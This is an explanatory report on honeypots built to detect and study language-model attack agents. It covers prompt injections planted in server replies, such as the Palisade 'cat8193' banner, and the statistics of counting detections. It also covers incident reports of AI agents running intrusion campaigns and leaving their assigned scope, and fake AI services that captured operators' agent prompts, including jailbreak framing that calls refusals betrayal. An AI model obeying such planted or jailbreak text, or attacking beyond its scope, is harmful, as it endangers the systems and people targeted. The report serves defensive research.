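# Honeypots for language-model agents: how such agents respond to decoys, junk data and hostile inputs

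## What honeypots are, and what an attack by a language-model agent looks like from the target

A honeypot is a decoy computer system with no legitimate users. Its owner puts it where attackers will find it and records what they do there. The decoy may pass for a web server, a company database or the gauge on a petrol station's tanks. Security teams have used honeypots since at least the 1980s, according to *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025). Some owners want to learn attackers' methods or get early warning of a break-in, and others want to keep an intruder busy with something worthless.

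Since late 2024, researchers have also built honeypots for a newer kind of intruder, the attack agent. An attack agent is a large language model with tools and a goal that carries out an attack in repeated steps, choosing its next step based on what the target sends back. Defenders can therefore use a honeypot to send the agent false passwords, endless worthless pages or text that reads like an order, and study whether it notices and whether noticing changes its behavior.

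### Why contact with a decoy is informative

The classic definition of a honeypot, from Spitzner's *Honeypots* (2003), is an "information system resource whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that ...". Nobody has a legitimate reason to use such a system, so a connection to it is probably a probe or an attack. On a working server, the same connection would be hard to spot among thousands of innocent ones. As a rough comparison, Spitzner gives one megabyte of logs a day instead of a gigabyte, and ten alerts instead of 10,000. But a honeypot records only the activity that reaches it, so its count of attackers includes only those who happened to find it.

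A honeytoken, or canary, applies the same idea to a piece of data, such as a fake credential, file or record, whose use alerts the defender. According to an article published by Symantec (2003), Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word that year on a mailing list about honeypots. The article's examples include a medical record for a nonexistent patient named John F. Kennedy, which no hospital employee has a reason to open, and an email to a chief financial officer containing a false login. Anyone who tries the login has been reading the officer's mail, and if each executive's mailbox holds a different login, the defender learns whose mailbox was read.

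Contact with a decoy has never been proof of malice. According to the Symantec article, an employee who opens a planted file may only be confused. Language-model agents make contact even weaker evidence, as Ghifiardi (2026) found in *Optional Traps*, a set of small laboratory studies. One agent in a simulated network was a legitimate client, with the correct access key in its instructions. It still fetched a debugging page, found a planted key there, used that key instead of its own, and lost its access. This was a single run with a small model (4 billion parameters), so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that the claim "no legitimate user touches a decoy" assumes users stick to what they were given.

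### Low and high interaction

Honeypots differ in how much they let an intruder do. A low-interaction honeypot imitates a service, perhaps only its login page. It is cheap and fairly safe, but an intruder who tries something its programmers did not foresee gets an error message. A high-interaction honeypot is a real machine with real software. It captures far more, including methods nobody expected, but it is riskier because an intruder who takes it over can use it to attack others. The owner therefore has to restrict its outgoing traffic.

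Cowrie, a widely used open-source honeypot, covers much of this range. It accepts logins over SSH and Telnet, two protocols for typing commands on a remote computer. By default it runs an emulated shell, a Python program that imitates a Unix machine, with a fake file system modelled on an old version of Debian Linux. The intruder can list directories and read a few files with invented contents, and Cowrie keeps a copy of anything the intruder downloads or uploads. Cowrie's documentation classes this shell as medium interaction. Cowrie can instead pass the session to a real machine and record it on the way. Cowrie's *Using the Proxy* calls this high-interaction because attackers can then run any Unix command.

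In every mode, the owner gets telemetry, which is the target's record of the requests, commands and logins in an attack, and when each happened. For example, the log records a failed login with the event name `cowrie.login.failed` and the username the intruder tried.

Many honeypots are easy to identify, but most visitors do not check. Bridges and colleagues describe a study that used 20 signatures, matched against the default replies of open-source honeypots, to find more than 19,000 of them on the internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield (Cowrie) Honeypot Stats and When Sessions Disconnect*, a review of about three years of data from six honeypots, describes much of the traffic as repeated visits by bots, which are scripts that try the same passwords and commands everywhere.

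*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that a fixed script may carry on with a host once it has selected it, whereas an agent can interpret an odd reply and reconsider whether the host is worth the effort. A honeypot's file system may therefore fool bots but not an agent. Whether agents actually use this ability has to be tested.

Writers use "LLM honeypot" to mean two things. Bridges and colleagues mostly mean a honeypot in which a language model imitates the system by inventing a plausible reply to each command, as an experimental mode of Cowrie does. Other researchers mean a honeypot for observing attackers that are themselves language models. This report covers the second kind, whatever software writes its replies.

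### One cycle of an attack

The model in an attack agent only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, gives it instructions and tools, opens connections and runs commands for it, and passes back the output. The operator is the person or group who sets the goal.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and attack agents work the same way. The harness combines its instructions, a description of the tools and the operator's goal into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as "run this command". After a request, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Earlier output stays in the prompt, so a false password from the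 fifth command can still be there at the fiftieth, unless the prompt has grown too long and the harness has replaced it with a summary.

Suppose an operator tells an agent to break into a server that is actually a honeypot. The model outputs `uname -a`, a routine command that prints the name and version of the operating system, and the harness sends it. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025), which describes one of the first honeypots for AI attackers, gives an example of what happens next. The honeypot returns the usual version details with an extra sentence in the middle, made to look like a system message about a secret command, `cat8193`, whose key is the name of the first US president. The harness adds the whole reply to the prompt, and the next command the honeypot receives is `cat8193 /Washington`. The honeypot then reports success and requests a poem about the agent's original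 purpose on the server, which is meant to reveal the operator's goal.

The extra sentence is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads and written so that the model takes it as an instruction. Programmers have blocked older kinds of injection by using a database's ability to keep commands separate from the data they act on. A language model has no such separation, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. The model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can make injections succeed less often by training models to give less weight to instructions that appear in data, but David C doubts that this will ever bring the success rate to zero.

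So everything the target returns is potential input to the model, and the defender writes part of what the attacker reads. The defender can't change the operator's goal or the harness's instructions, and the harness may alter the target's output before the model sees it. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) catalogued such alterations in *Say Shibboleth*, a study of how to identify attackers' software. Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, masks strings that look like secret keys, leaving the first six and last four characters. Other harnesses leave keys alone, and all of them truncate long output. If a planted key is mangled before it reaches the model, the login with it will fail or never happen, and the honeypot's owner may mistake the effect of the harness's alteration for caution by the model.

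### What telemetry leaves out

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat intelligence team, has documented a campaign in which both sides of the cycle are visible. The operator used the DeepSeek model in the Hermes Agent harness. In the session that Unit 42 recovered, from May 2026, the only human input it found was the initial task. The agent listed 84 servers running Langflow and found one with a vulnerable version, but the exploit failed because of how the server's owner had configured it. The model then wrote that it was stuck, that there were probably no exploitable Langflow machines, and that it should look for a flaw affecting more machines. After surveying ten product families, it moved on to n8n, where login requirements stopped it.

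Telemetry from the Langflow server could have shown an attempted exploit followed by no further activity. Unit 42 knows why the activity stopped only because the agent had started a file server in the operator's home directory, which accidentally exposed the agent's session logs to anyone who looked.

The defender of a public honeypot usually sees only the agent's requests and commands, cannot read the model's messages or reasoning, and cannot question it directly. Pasquini and colleagues call this position "blind and passive". If a session ends early, the agent may have recognised the trap, or it may have run out of budget, found an easier target or hit a time limit in its harness. The SANS review suggests that session length and the last commands before a disconnection could help indicate whether an intruder has identified a honeypot. These are only hints, and a laboratory test from Ghifiardi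 shows how badly such hints can mislead. A group of agents sent all 90 of its requests for protected records to an address that did not exist, so its failure to get any records could be mistaken for a successful defence.

In a laboratory, researchers run the attacker themselves, so they can keep the model's visible reasoning and its final report to the operator. They can also interview it. Pasquini and colleagues keep the agent's prompt intact after an attack and ask, as if they were the operator, whether it thought the target was a honeypot and why it behaved as it did. The answers need careful interpretation because the question itself introduces the idea of a honeypot. A model may also leave things out of its written reasoning. Still, these sources provide far more information than a server log, which is why almost all measurements of whether agents recognize honeypots come from laboratories.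 A public honeypot can show that an agent recognized it only if the agent happens to write its suspicion into something the target records. The limitation of laboratory studies is that researchers choose the model, the harness and the task, and a criminal operator may choose differently.

### What an agent may be fed, and how it may respond

The material that defenders put in front of agents falls into three groups, with different purposes.

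- Believable decoys are fakes that resemble something valuable. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had a language model read a web application's source code and plan false pages and honeytokens to suit it. The purpose is to expose the attacker or draw it away from the real system.
- Junk data has no value to the agent: fabricated records, meaningless text, endless pages or tasks that lead nowhere. One of Ghifiardi's decoys answered every request with a lead to yet another page. The idea is older than language models. Spitzner describes "sticky" honeypots, which held worms up by stalling their network connections. Against an agent there is also a bill to run up, because its operator pays for the model's use, and Bridges and colleagues speak of "denial-of-wallet" attacks.
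- Hostile material acts against the agent or its operator. It includes prompt injections and booby-trapped files that give the defender control of the attacker's machine. Pasquini and colleagues regard such files as a form of hacking back, and for that reason not generally usable.

A single page can contain decoys, junk data and hostile inputs, but they test different things. Believing a well-made fake key is hardly a blunder, since a careful human might believe it too. An agent that is still requesting new junk pages after four thousand of them doesn't know when to stop. An agent that obeys an instruction in a server's reply is treating text from the target as if it came from its operator.

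An agent's response also has several parts, and experiments often measure only one of them. The first is noticing, when the model treats something as suspicious. Researchers can't observe this directly, and a model can encounter the evidence without becoming suspicious. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) ran the same attack agent with and without an explanation of the signs of a honeypot in its prompt. The signs occurred at nearly identical rates in both groups, but only the agents given the explanation generally interpreted them as deception.

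Researchers can record what an agent says, so recognition here means that the agent states in its reasoning, its report or an answer that something is fake, a trap or an injection. An agent may notice one of these without saying so, and it may label one item correctly without suspecting the target as a whole. Roh and colleagues tested ARTEX, an open-source attack framework released in July 2026 and since used in real intrusions. In five runs, ARTEX's report called one item a decoy but presented another planted secret as genuine.

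An agent takes the bait when it acts on a decoy, whether or not it has recognised it. Roh and colleagues cite questionnaire results in which agents still acted on traps they had just named. An agent can also avoid decoys without recognising them. In two of Ghifiardi's sessions, an agent touched none of the decoys and reached the protected records in six requests. In the target's log it could look like a wary intruder, but it had no use for the decoys because it had found a genuine leaked key on the way.

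## Public honeypots that count AI attackers

Anyone who wants to watch AI agents carry out attacks on the open internet must first pick them out from an enormous number of bots. In autumn 2024, Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set out to count these agents with decoys.

### How the Palisade honeypot picks out an agent

Reworr and Volkov modified Cowrie, an open-source imitation of a Unix machine, to look less like a default installation. They gave it a vulnerable version of SSH, changed the default users and standard outputs, and ran it on ten addresses in various countries. They pointed official-sounding domain names at it, such as `gov-defense-dev.il`, to attract attackers. They also got it indexed by Shodan and Censys, two search engines that hackers use to find machines on the internet.

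Injected messages appear in the login banner, the output of common commands, and some of the files. In the banner message, a sender identified as "Sam" addresses the reader as an LLM and asks it to return the command `cat8193` before starting its task. A bot that runs a fixed list of commands would ignore this request.

The two researchers based the wording on their own tests with agents. A blunt order to ignore all previous instructions worked less often than a message presented as important. That message worked less well when it asked for the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent gets from its operator. So the researchers ask in two steps. The first request is odd but harmless, like the one for `cat8193`, and answering it is enough to count as a detection. Only visitors who comply get the second request, which asks about their instructions or purpose.

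A person can also read the message and obey it, so the test includes a timing rule. Reworr and Volkov timed agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that they replied about as quickly to an injected prompt as to a normal one, whereas a human needs time to read, think and type. The second version of their paper, from January 2025, sets the cutoff at 1.7 seconds. A visitor who obeys an injected message counts as a "potential" agent, and one who also replies within the cutoff counts as "confirmed". Speed alone would not identify agents, because about 96% of all recorded interactions took place within 1.5 seconds, and most of those visitors were presumably bots.

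Two of the detections illustrate the rule. In one session, the visitor followed the "important message" and responded in 1.6 seconds on average. It never revealed its system prompt, so even this best case passed only the first of the two steps. In an earlier session, the visitor also responded to the injected messages but often waited more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person, though they could not rule out a slow agent.

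### Eight detections in eight million attempts

The first version of the paper, from October 2024, covers a few weeks, and the second covers about three months. Reworr and Volkov then kept a running total on a public dashboard.

| Date of count | Attempts recorded | Potential agents | Potential agents per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | 7.4 |
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | 1.0 |
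| February 2025 | 10,832,565 | 8 | 0.7 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 0.8 |

When the thing being counted is this rare, a tiny error rate can produce the whole count. Let N be the number of attempts, A the number made by agents, s the share of agent attempts that the test catches, and f the share of all other attempts that it flags by mistake. Then

expected detections = A × s + (N − A) × f

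Suppose no agents visited, so A is zero, and f is one in a million. With 8,130,731 attempts, the test would still produce about eight detections, which is what Reworr and Volkov had. Now suppose agents made ten of the attempts and the test detected half of those. There would be five genuine detections and about eight false ones, so each detection would have a 38% chance of being genuine. If f were one in ten million instead, that chance would be 86%.

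It is very hard to tell which of these is closer to the truth. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate f is below one in a million, a researcher would need about three million attempts known not to come from agents, with no false alarms among them, and nobody has such a collection. Because the live traffic produced only eight detections in total, f is very unlikely to be above two in a million, but it could be anything below that.

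The calculation is a bit unfair to the test because it spreads the errors evenly over eight million attempts. A bot that replays a fixed list will never type `cat8193 /Washington`, so nearly all the false alarms should come from people, and there must have been far fewer people than attempts. Still, eight is not many people, and a human intruder who reads about a secret command might well try it out of curiosity. Also, because the October 2024 version of the paper printed the injected messages, a security researcher who had read it could have recognised the server and played along for fun.

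The timing rule should remove most of these people, but it also removes most of the detections. In February 2025, the dashboard listed one confirmed agent.

The detections aren't independent either. The eight in February 2025 came from four addresses, and two neighbouring addresses in India accounted for six of the detections. None of those six passed the timing test. They may all have come from one curious person or one slow agent that kept coming back, in which case there were only three visitors.

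By December 2025, Reworr and Volkov had recorded 14 potential agents from seven addresses and confirmed three of them. Three addresses with repeat visits accounted for ten detections, but again none of these passed the timing test. One of the confirmed agents, at an address in Singapore, had been listed in February as only potential. It still had only one detection, so its label had changed without a new visit, which suggests that the line between the two categories is not very firm.

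The rate in the last column of the table fell steeply after the first few weeks, but this is not reliable evidence of a trend. The denominator counts attempts rather than attackers, and a single address made 156,368 of them. A bot that active lowers the agents' share of the traffic even if as many agents visit as before.

### What the test misses

Even if every detection were genuine, the count would equal the true number of agent visits multiplied by s, the unknown share that the test catches. If the test catches half of all agent visits, eight detections imply 16 visits. If it catches 1%, they imply 800, and if it catches 0.1%, they imply 8,000. Even 8,000 visits would be only about one attempt in a thousand. The Palisade data therefore support fairly well the conclusion that agents made up a very small share of the attacks on ordinary SSH servers in late 2024, but they are much weaker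 evidence of how many agents there were.

The test catches an agent only if several conditions hold, the first being that the injected message reaches the model. It may not, because agents often run ready-made programs instead of typing each command. In the campaign that Unit 42 documented, the DeepSeek agent ran a public exploit script against its list of Langflow servers, ten at a time. A message hidden in the servers' replies would have gone to the script first. Reworr and Volkov also point out that their honeypot cannot detect other uses of AI in hacking, such as speeding up fuzzing, which is feeding software strange inputs to find bugs.

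The model also has to obey the injected instruction, and developers are training models not to. Pasquini and colleagues give this as a reason to design traps that work without an injection. *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* (@IT, 2026) reports that the security company NebuSec tried direct prompt injection against the attack framework ARTEX eight times without success. Eight attempts are few, and an injection that works 30% of the time would have about a 1 in 17 chance of failing all eight. But a test that depends on obedience is less useful against such a tool than it was against the agents of 2024.

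To count as confirmed, an agent must also respond quickly. Reworr and Volkov based the time limit on GPT-4o agents, which answered straight away. But many newer models write out long reasoning before they act, and an operator can add delays.

The 2025 figures are therefore hard to interpret. Between February and December the total rose from eight to 14. The dashboard would have looked the same whether agents were about as common as before and the test worked as well as before, or three times as many agents came and the test caught a third as large a share of them.

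### Agents identified by their behavior

Later deployments have relied less on whether the visitor obeys injected instructions and more on how it behaves. The security researcher Mario Candela set up a fake website with Beelzebub, an open-source honeypot framework, and put both fake credentials and injected instructions in its pages. Within hours it recorded 58 requests over 19 minutes from one address. Candela concluded that the visitor was an agent because it switched between several tools (the command-line program curl, Python, and something that identified itself as a browser) and picked the fake credentials out of comments in the page's source code. It also sent its requests in bursts and changed its strategy partway through.

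These actions suggest an AI agent, but a competent human could have done all of them. Experienced intruders use several tools and read page source, and 58 requests in 19 minutes is about one every 20 seconds, a pace a person can manage. The requests may also have come from more than one visitor, because the address was an exit node of Tor, an anonymity network whose users share exit addresses.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a stronger case from MadPot, a much larger network of tens of thousands of decoys. AWS presented a year of results on 3 December 2026, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). One decoy imitated an MCP server, which offers tools to AI models. A visitor asked for the list of tools and, 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, correctly used the one that gave out fake cloud credentials. The visitor tested the credentials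 within ten seconds and then opened a second connection over SSH. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error.

AWS has "moderate" confidence that this was an autonomous agent. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) explains that a human would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing mistake, while a fixed script could have matched the pace but could not have used tools it had never seen. However, a script might have made the opening move, because an MCP server describes its tools in a format that software can read and the script could have searched for the word "credentials". The 348 milliseconds would also be fast for a language model. The rest is harder to explain with a script, because the visitor tried five ways of getting the (synthetic) data out, changed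 its approach after each failure, and paused longest, for 30 to 68 seconds, when it changed strategy.

Those pauses also affect how the Palisade count would classify this visitor. It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or one every eight seconds on average. About a quarter of the actions came within half a second of the previous one, but judged by its average pace, the visitor would have been too slow for the 1.7-second rule and been recorded as a possible human.

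AWS also saw a criminal use a team of agents for jobs such as guessing passwords and looking for open ports, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). The press accounts of the study give no total for agents. The 800% in that headline is the growth in all attempts to exploit AI software between the first and third quarters of 2026, not just those made by agents. The base-rate problem would apply to any total for agents on a far larger scale, because MadPot records almost two billion interactions a day. A test that was wrong once in a million times would wrongly flag about 2,000 of them daily.

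Honeypots can identify AI attackers by looking for evidence that a human or a bot is unlikely to produce. Some MadPot decoys pose as services that sell access to AI models, and by early November 2026 they had received requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' own working records, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. NebuSec's ArtexPot is a set of decoys with booby-trapped files that open a connection back from the attacker's machine. NebuSec has run them on its own website since 15 November 2026. @IT reports five verified sessions, two from ARTEX and three from a framework that NebuSec could not name.

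Access to the attacking machine makes it much clearer what kind of software was running on it, but it is still unclear who was running that software. NebuSec published its report on ArtexPot on 28 November and observed the visits on 30 November, so some of the visitors may have been readers who wanted to see what would happen. Any count of agents includes some run by researchers and curious people, and with only five sessions, a couple of those would make up a large share of the total.

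### Attackers who choose their targets

Three incident reports from 2026 describe agents whose discovery did not depend on honeypots. The reports are later than the last Palisade figures above, so they don't contradict those figures. But they show how real operators pick their targets, and therefore what a public decoy would have recorded.

Unit 42 published its analysis of the DeepSeek and Hermes Agent campaign on 30 July 2026. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the operator gave only one instruction, over the messaging app Telegram. The agent then looked for targets with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, which listed 25,209 machines in China running the automation software n8n. The agent sampled about 100 of these and checked the version on roughly 40, of which three had a vulnerable version.

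Unit 42 thinks the agent narrowed its search in this way to save computing costs. A decoy that imitated an ordinary SSH server would not have attracted this agent. Even a perfect imitation of n8n, located in China and listed on FOFA, would have had about a 1 in 630 chance of a visit if the agent picked at random. The visit would usually have been a single curl request for the version number, which looks the same whether a model or a bot sends it.

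The same operator also attacked by hand. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across both kinds of attack, but the confirmed damage came from the manual attacks, which stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. A honeypot that caught this operator might therefore have recorded a manual attack rather than an AI-driven one.

Microsoft's report, published on 21 October 2026, describes a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX from September or earlier. Between 10 and 14 October it tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed more than 151,000 times. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) notes that Microsoft saw no successful login from these attempts. The group succeeded with stolen credentials belonging to cloud applications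 from ConnectWise, which sells software to IT providers. ConnectWise's customers had already given those applications access to their systems.

The group used these credentials to try to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in Microsoft's cloud. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) reports that most of the targeting failed, but several attacks led to privileged access, some in under three hours. Although the attack involved an agent framework, the activity that victims could see looked like an ordinary script. The security firm Huntress saw the attackers go through tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and inferred that they were using a script with a target list, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

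A decoy on a random internet address could not have recorded those sign-ins, because they went to Microsoft's login service and to tenants with a connection to ConnectWise. ARTEX's design makes such targeting normal. The operator first defines the scope of the attack, and the agents then plan within it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). NebuSec saw ARTEX leave its assigned scope in six of 36 laboratory runs, but it went to places such as its own internal network and well-known outside services, where a stranger's decoy is unlikely to be.

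Amazon described an even clearer case of chosen targets, recounted in IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*. In September 2026, operators gave a set of agents called Cairn lists of university addresses in East Asia and told them to gain control of the machines. The agents spent about 16 hours and 148 actions on one database without success. They averaged one action every six and a half minutes, which was too slow for timing alone to identify them as machines.

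Incident reports also have a selection problem. Amazon learned of the Cairn operation because someone had left its control server open to the internet, much as Unit 42 had found the Hermes Agent's file server. Operators who don't make that mistake may appear in neither incident reports nor honeypot data. Public decoys are best at catching attackers who scan the whole internet, as some attackers with agents do. Microsoft has also seen ARTEX scanning internet-facing systems in general, and by November 2026 it had named six groups that use the framework, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

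Attackers who work from a target list are easier to catch with a decoy on that list. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in November 2026 that agentic attack tools "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find, though it warned that later ones may be stealthier. Such tools therefore have a good chance of touching a decoy inside a targeted organisation. One fake account among the 327 that Storm-0940 attacked would have logged about 460 wrong passwords on average. These would have alerted its owner to the attack at once, but they would not have shown whether a model was behind it.

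## Fake AI services and the attackers' instructions they capture

Defenders can rarely tell from server logs whether a model is behind an attack, let alone what its operator told it to do. They can learn both by running a honeypot that imitates a model server for attackers to use. Some operators run their attack agents on a stranger's model to avoid paying for their own. If the stranger's server is a decoy, the operator's harness sends it the agent's instructions, list of tools and session history.

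### Why the whole prompt arrives

These decoys imitate software that many organisations leave open to the internet. Ollama runs models on the owner's hardware and requires no password by default. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests to paid providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic using its owner's keys. An attacker who finds an open server can use it by entering its address in the harness's settings, without needing an exploit. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking". *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig coined the word in 2024 for attackers who ran models on stolen cloud accounts.

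Security researchers at Zenity Labs point out that the server keeps no memory of earlier requests, so the client has to send the agent's whole prompt every time. A single request can therefore be enough to capture that prompt.

The decoy takes the model's place in the cycle, but the attacker's harness still runs the tools. If the decoy replied as a capable model would, by requesting a scan of some address, the harness might well carry it out. A fully realistic decoy could therefore direct an attack on a stranger. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a design for fake AI services, rules out running a model or forwarding tool calls, and has the operating system block outgoing traffic in case the decoy's own software misbehaves.

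In an ordinary honeypot, the attacker's model reads the decoy's replies, but a fake AI service stands in for that model, so its replies go to a program, and perhaps to a person watching it, rather than to a model. These honeypots therefore provide excellent evidence of what operators tell their agents, but very little evidence of whether a model recognises junk.

### Complete agents and what they were told to do

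In the summer of 2026, Symantec ran a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Most visitors were looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. But one request contained a complete attack agent, with about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, breaking into web frameworks, copying databases and controlling a botnet. Its prompt allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the model was supposed to keep finding and infecting targets and installing cryptocurrency miners on them.

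The operators evidently expected commercial models to refuse. One part of the prompt described reading keys and configuration files as ordinary development work. Another part told the model to play a fictional companion devoted to the operator, described any refusal as betrayal, and banned words such as "illegal" from the model's code replies.

This evidence shows only what the agent was told to do. The honeypot did not execute the agent's tools, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, so Symantec did not see the agent scan, steal or infect anything. The 100,000 steps are a limit, and a real run might have stopped after 20. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* nevertheless states that the agent deployed miners and stole credentials, although it notes that Symantec's report doesn't give the number of victims compromised or of attackers who sent the requests.

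A captured prompt can come from an attack in progress or from somebody trying out a tool. Zenity Labs caught examples of both in March 2026:

- One client sent a 140,000-character prompt for Strix, an autonomous tool for testing a system's defences by attacking it. It told the agent to work for at least 2,000 steps and aimed it at a real French auction site.
- Another client sent the definitions of 150 attack tools from a framework called HexStrike AI, but no target. Zenity Labs thinks this operator was still setting up.
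- A third used OpenAI's Codex harness with a persona apparently written for reverse-engineering websites. In 18 requests, its user messages contained only test strings such as "hello". The harness also gave away a GitHub username, probably the operator's, in a request header.

Clark describes the clearest case of a test. On 12 June 2026, an attack tool began using an exposed Ollama server that Sysdig could observe (Clark doesn't call it a honeypot). The tool prompted the model to find vulnerabilities, write exploits and extract passwords from stolen files. It ran for about eight and a half hours and returned two days later. Every target was on a private network. Some were practice applications the operator had built, and other addresses matched the range used by Hack The Box, a hacking course with its own labs. The operator added new stages to the prompts during the first day and rewrote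 others after dozens of calls. Clark concludes that the operator was developing the tool and leaves open whether it had a legitimate purpose, though using someone else's server without permission was not legitimate.

The wording of a prompt can't settle this question. The tool's prompts repeatedly described the work as authorised, and so did the Strix prompt aimed at the auction site. The agent's target is better evidence. In Symantec's case, the prompt described targets only by type, but a day later a second request, from a different address, asked the model to decode a string. The string was a working script for installing a miner, apparently on servers that handle video from cameras. Someone who was only testing a harness would seem to have little need for such a script.

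Captured prompts also contain defences that an ordinary honeypot would not reveal. The prompt for the password-extracting stage of Clark's tool included a warning to treat the contents of any file as untrusted data and never to follow instructions inside it. If the agent had ignored a prompt injection hidden in a file on a decoy server, the server's owner might have credited the model's training, unaware of the operator's warning.

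Session history can reveal more than instructions because it can include the agent's own account of what it has done. According to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, the working records that AI agents sent to Amazon's MadPot decoys included the agents' reported findings. Amazon could not verify all the outcomes in these records. It has moderate confidence that the tool used was ARTEX. In tests by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine, so its account of its own successes deserves some suspicion.

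### Clients who may not be attackers

In August 2026, a researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center set up a decoy Ollama server offering a few ordinary models. After scanners found it, other people connected and asked for models it did not have. Ullrich (2026), in *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026*, infers that someone had advertised the server to clients as a much better model, such as the latest version of Anthropic's Opus. Security Arsenal (2026), in *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions*, adds that the server ended up in directories of "free" models for developers.

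The decoy then received a real coding-agent session, including the conversation so far, listings of the user's files, the directories the agent was working in and the tools it could run on the user's machine. The honeypot triggered none of those tools, according to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a short summary of the case. A criminal who owned the server could have replied with a tool call, and an agent set to run commands without asking would have run it.

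The person behind this session may well have picked a free model from a list without knowing whose server it was. If so, they are closer to a victim than an attacker, a serious exception to the assumption that a honeypot has no legitimate users, and the honeypot's owner ends up holding a bystander's data. The middleman is at fault but may appear in the log only as another scanner.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a study of fake Ollama servers, contains a possible sign of the same trade. The researchers recorded 172 system prompts on the servers' main prompting address, and every one told the model to pretend to be a stronger model, either `kimi-k2.7-code` or `glm-5.2`. Elzer and colleagues don't connect this with reselling, but a middleman passing off a cheap model as an expensive one would need a prompt like this.

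### Most requests come from scanners

The captured agents make up a tiny part of the traffic. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys for 84 days, until 20 September 2026, and logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for information such as the software version or the list of models. Some visitors attempted attacks, such as trying to read password files or to install miners through the function that creates a new model. A few chat requests included tools the model could use to read and write files. But Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use the decoys to run an attack on a third party.

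HIVE-AI, a honeypot by Yáñez and Tobón, imitated five AI services at a single site and collected 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. Elzer and colleagues, who report these figures, describe HIVE-AI mainly as a test of the software that analyses the captured requests. That software uses a language model, so it needs protection against prompt injections that attackers put in their requests. Yáñez and Tobón did not map the attacks in detail.

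Many visitors to fake AI services only want to find out whether a model is there. Stevens (2026), *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the question in the title repeatedly in a honeypot's logs. Stevens interprets it as a search for open models, not necessarily to exploit them. Counts of "attacks" usually include such visitors. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports that the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* reports that GreyNoise traced about 80,000 requests for lists of models to two addresses.

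The number of addresses doesn't reliably show the number of attackers, which adds to the counting problem with Palisade's honeypot. Clark attributes sessions from four addresses to one operator, because the tool and its practice targets were the same. A reseller could also send many customers' requests through one address, which would make the count too low. In the *OllamaDrama* data, 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys. Elzer and colleagues suggest that either few attackers scan widely, or the ones who scan widely spread their work over many addresses. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, 22% of all the traffic in the study.

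A decoy tool server shows more clearly what share of visitors go on to attack, because an attack there takes more than a prompt. OffSeq summarises a decoy that imitated an MCP server from May to July 2026. Of about 1,000 sources that reached it, 596 used the right protocol and 24 exploited the server.

### What the decoys replied and what the clients did next

Zenity Labs observed that operators typically send a "hello" before the full prompt. If a decoy does not reply sensibly, they may never send that prompt, leaving the decoy nothing more to capture. Finding no attacks on third parties may therefore mean either that such attacks are rare or that the decoys failed this first check.

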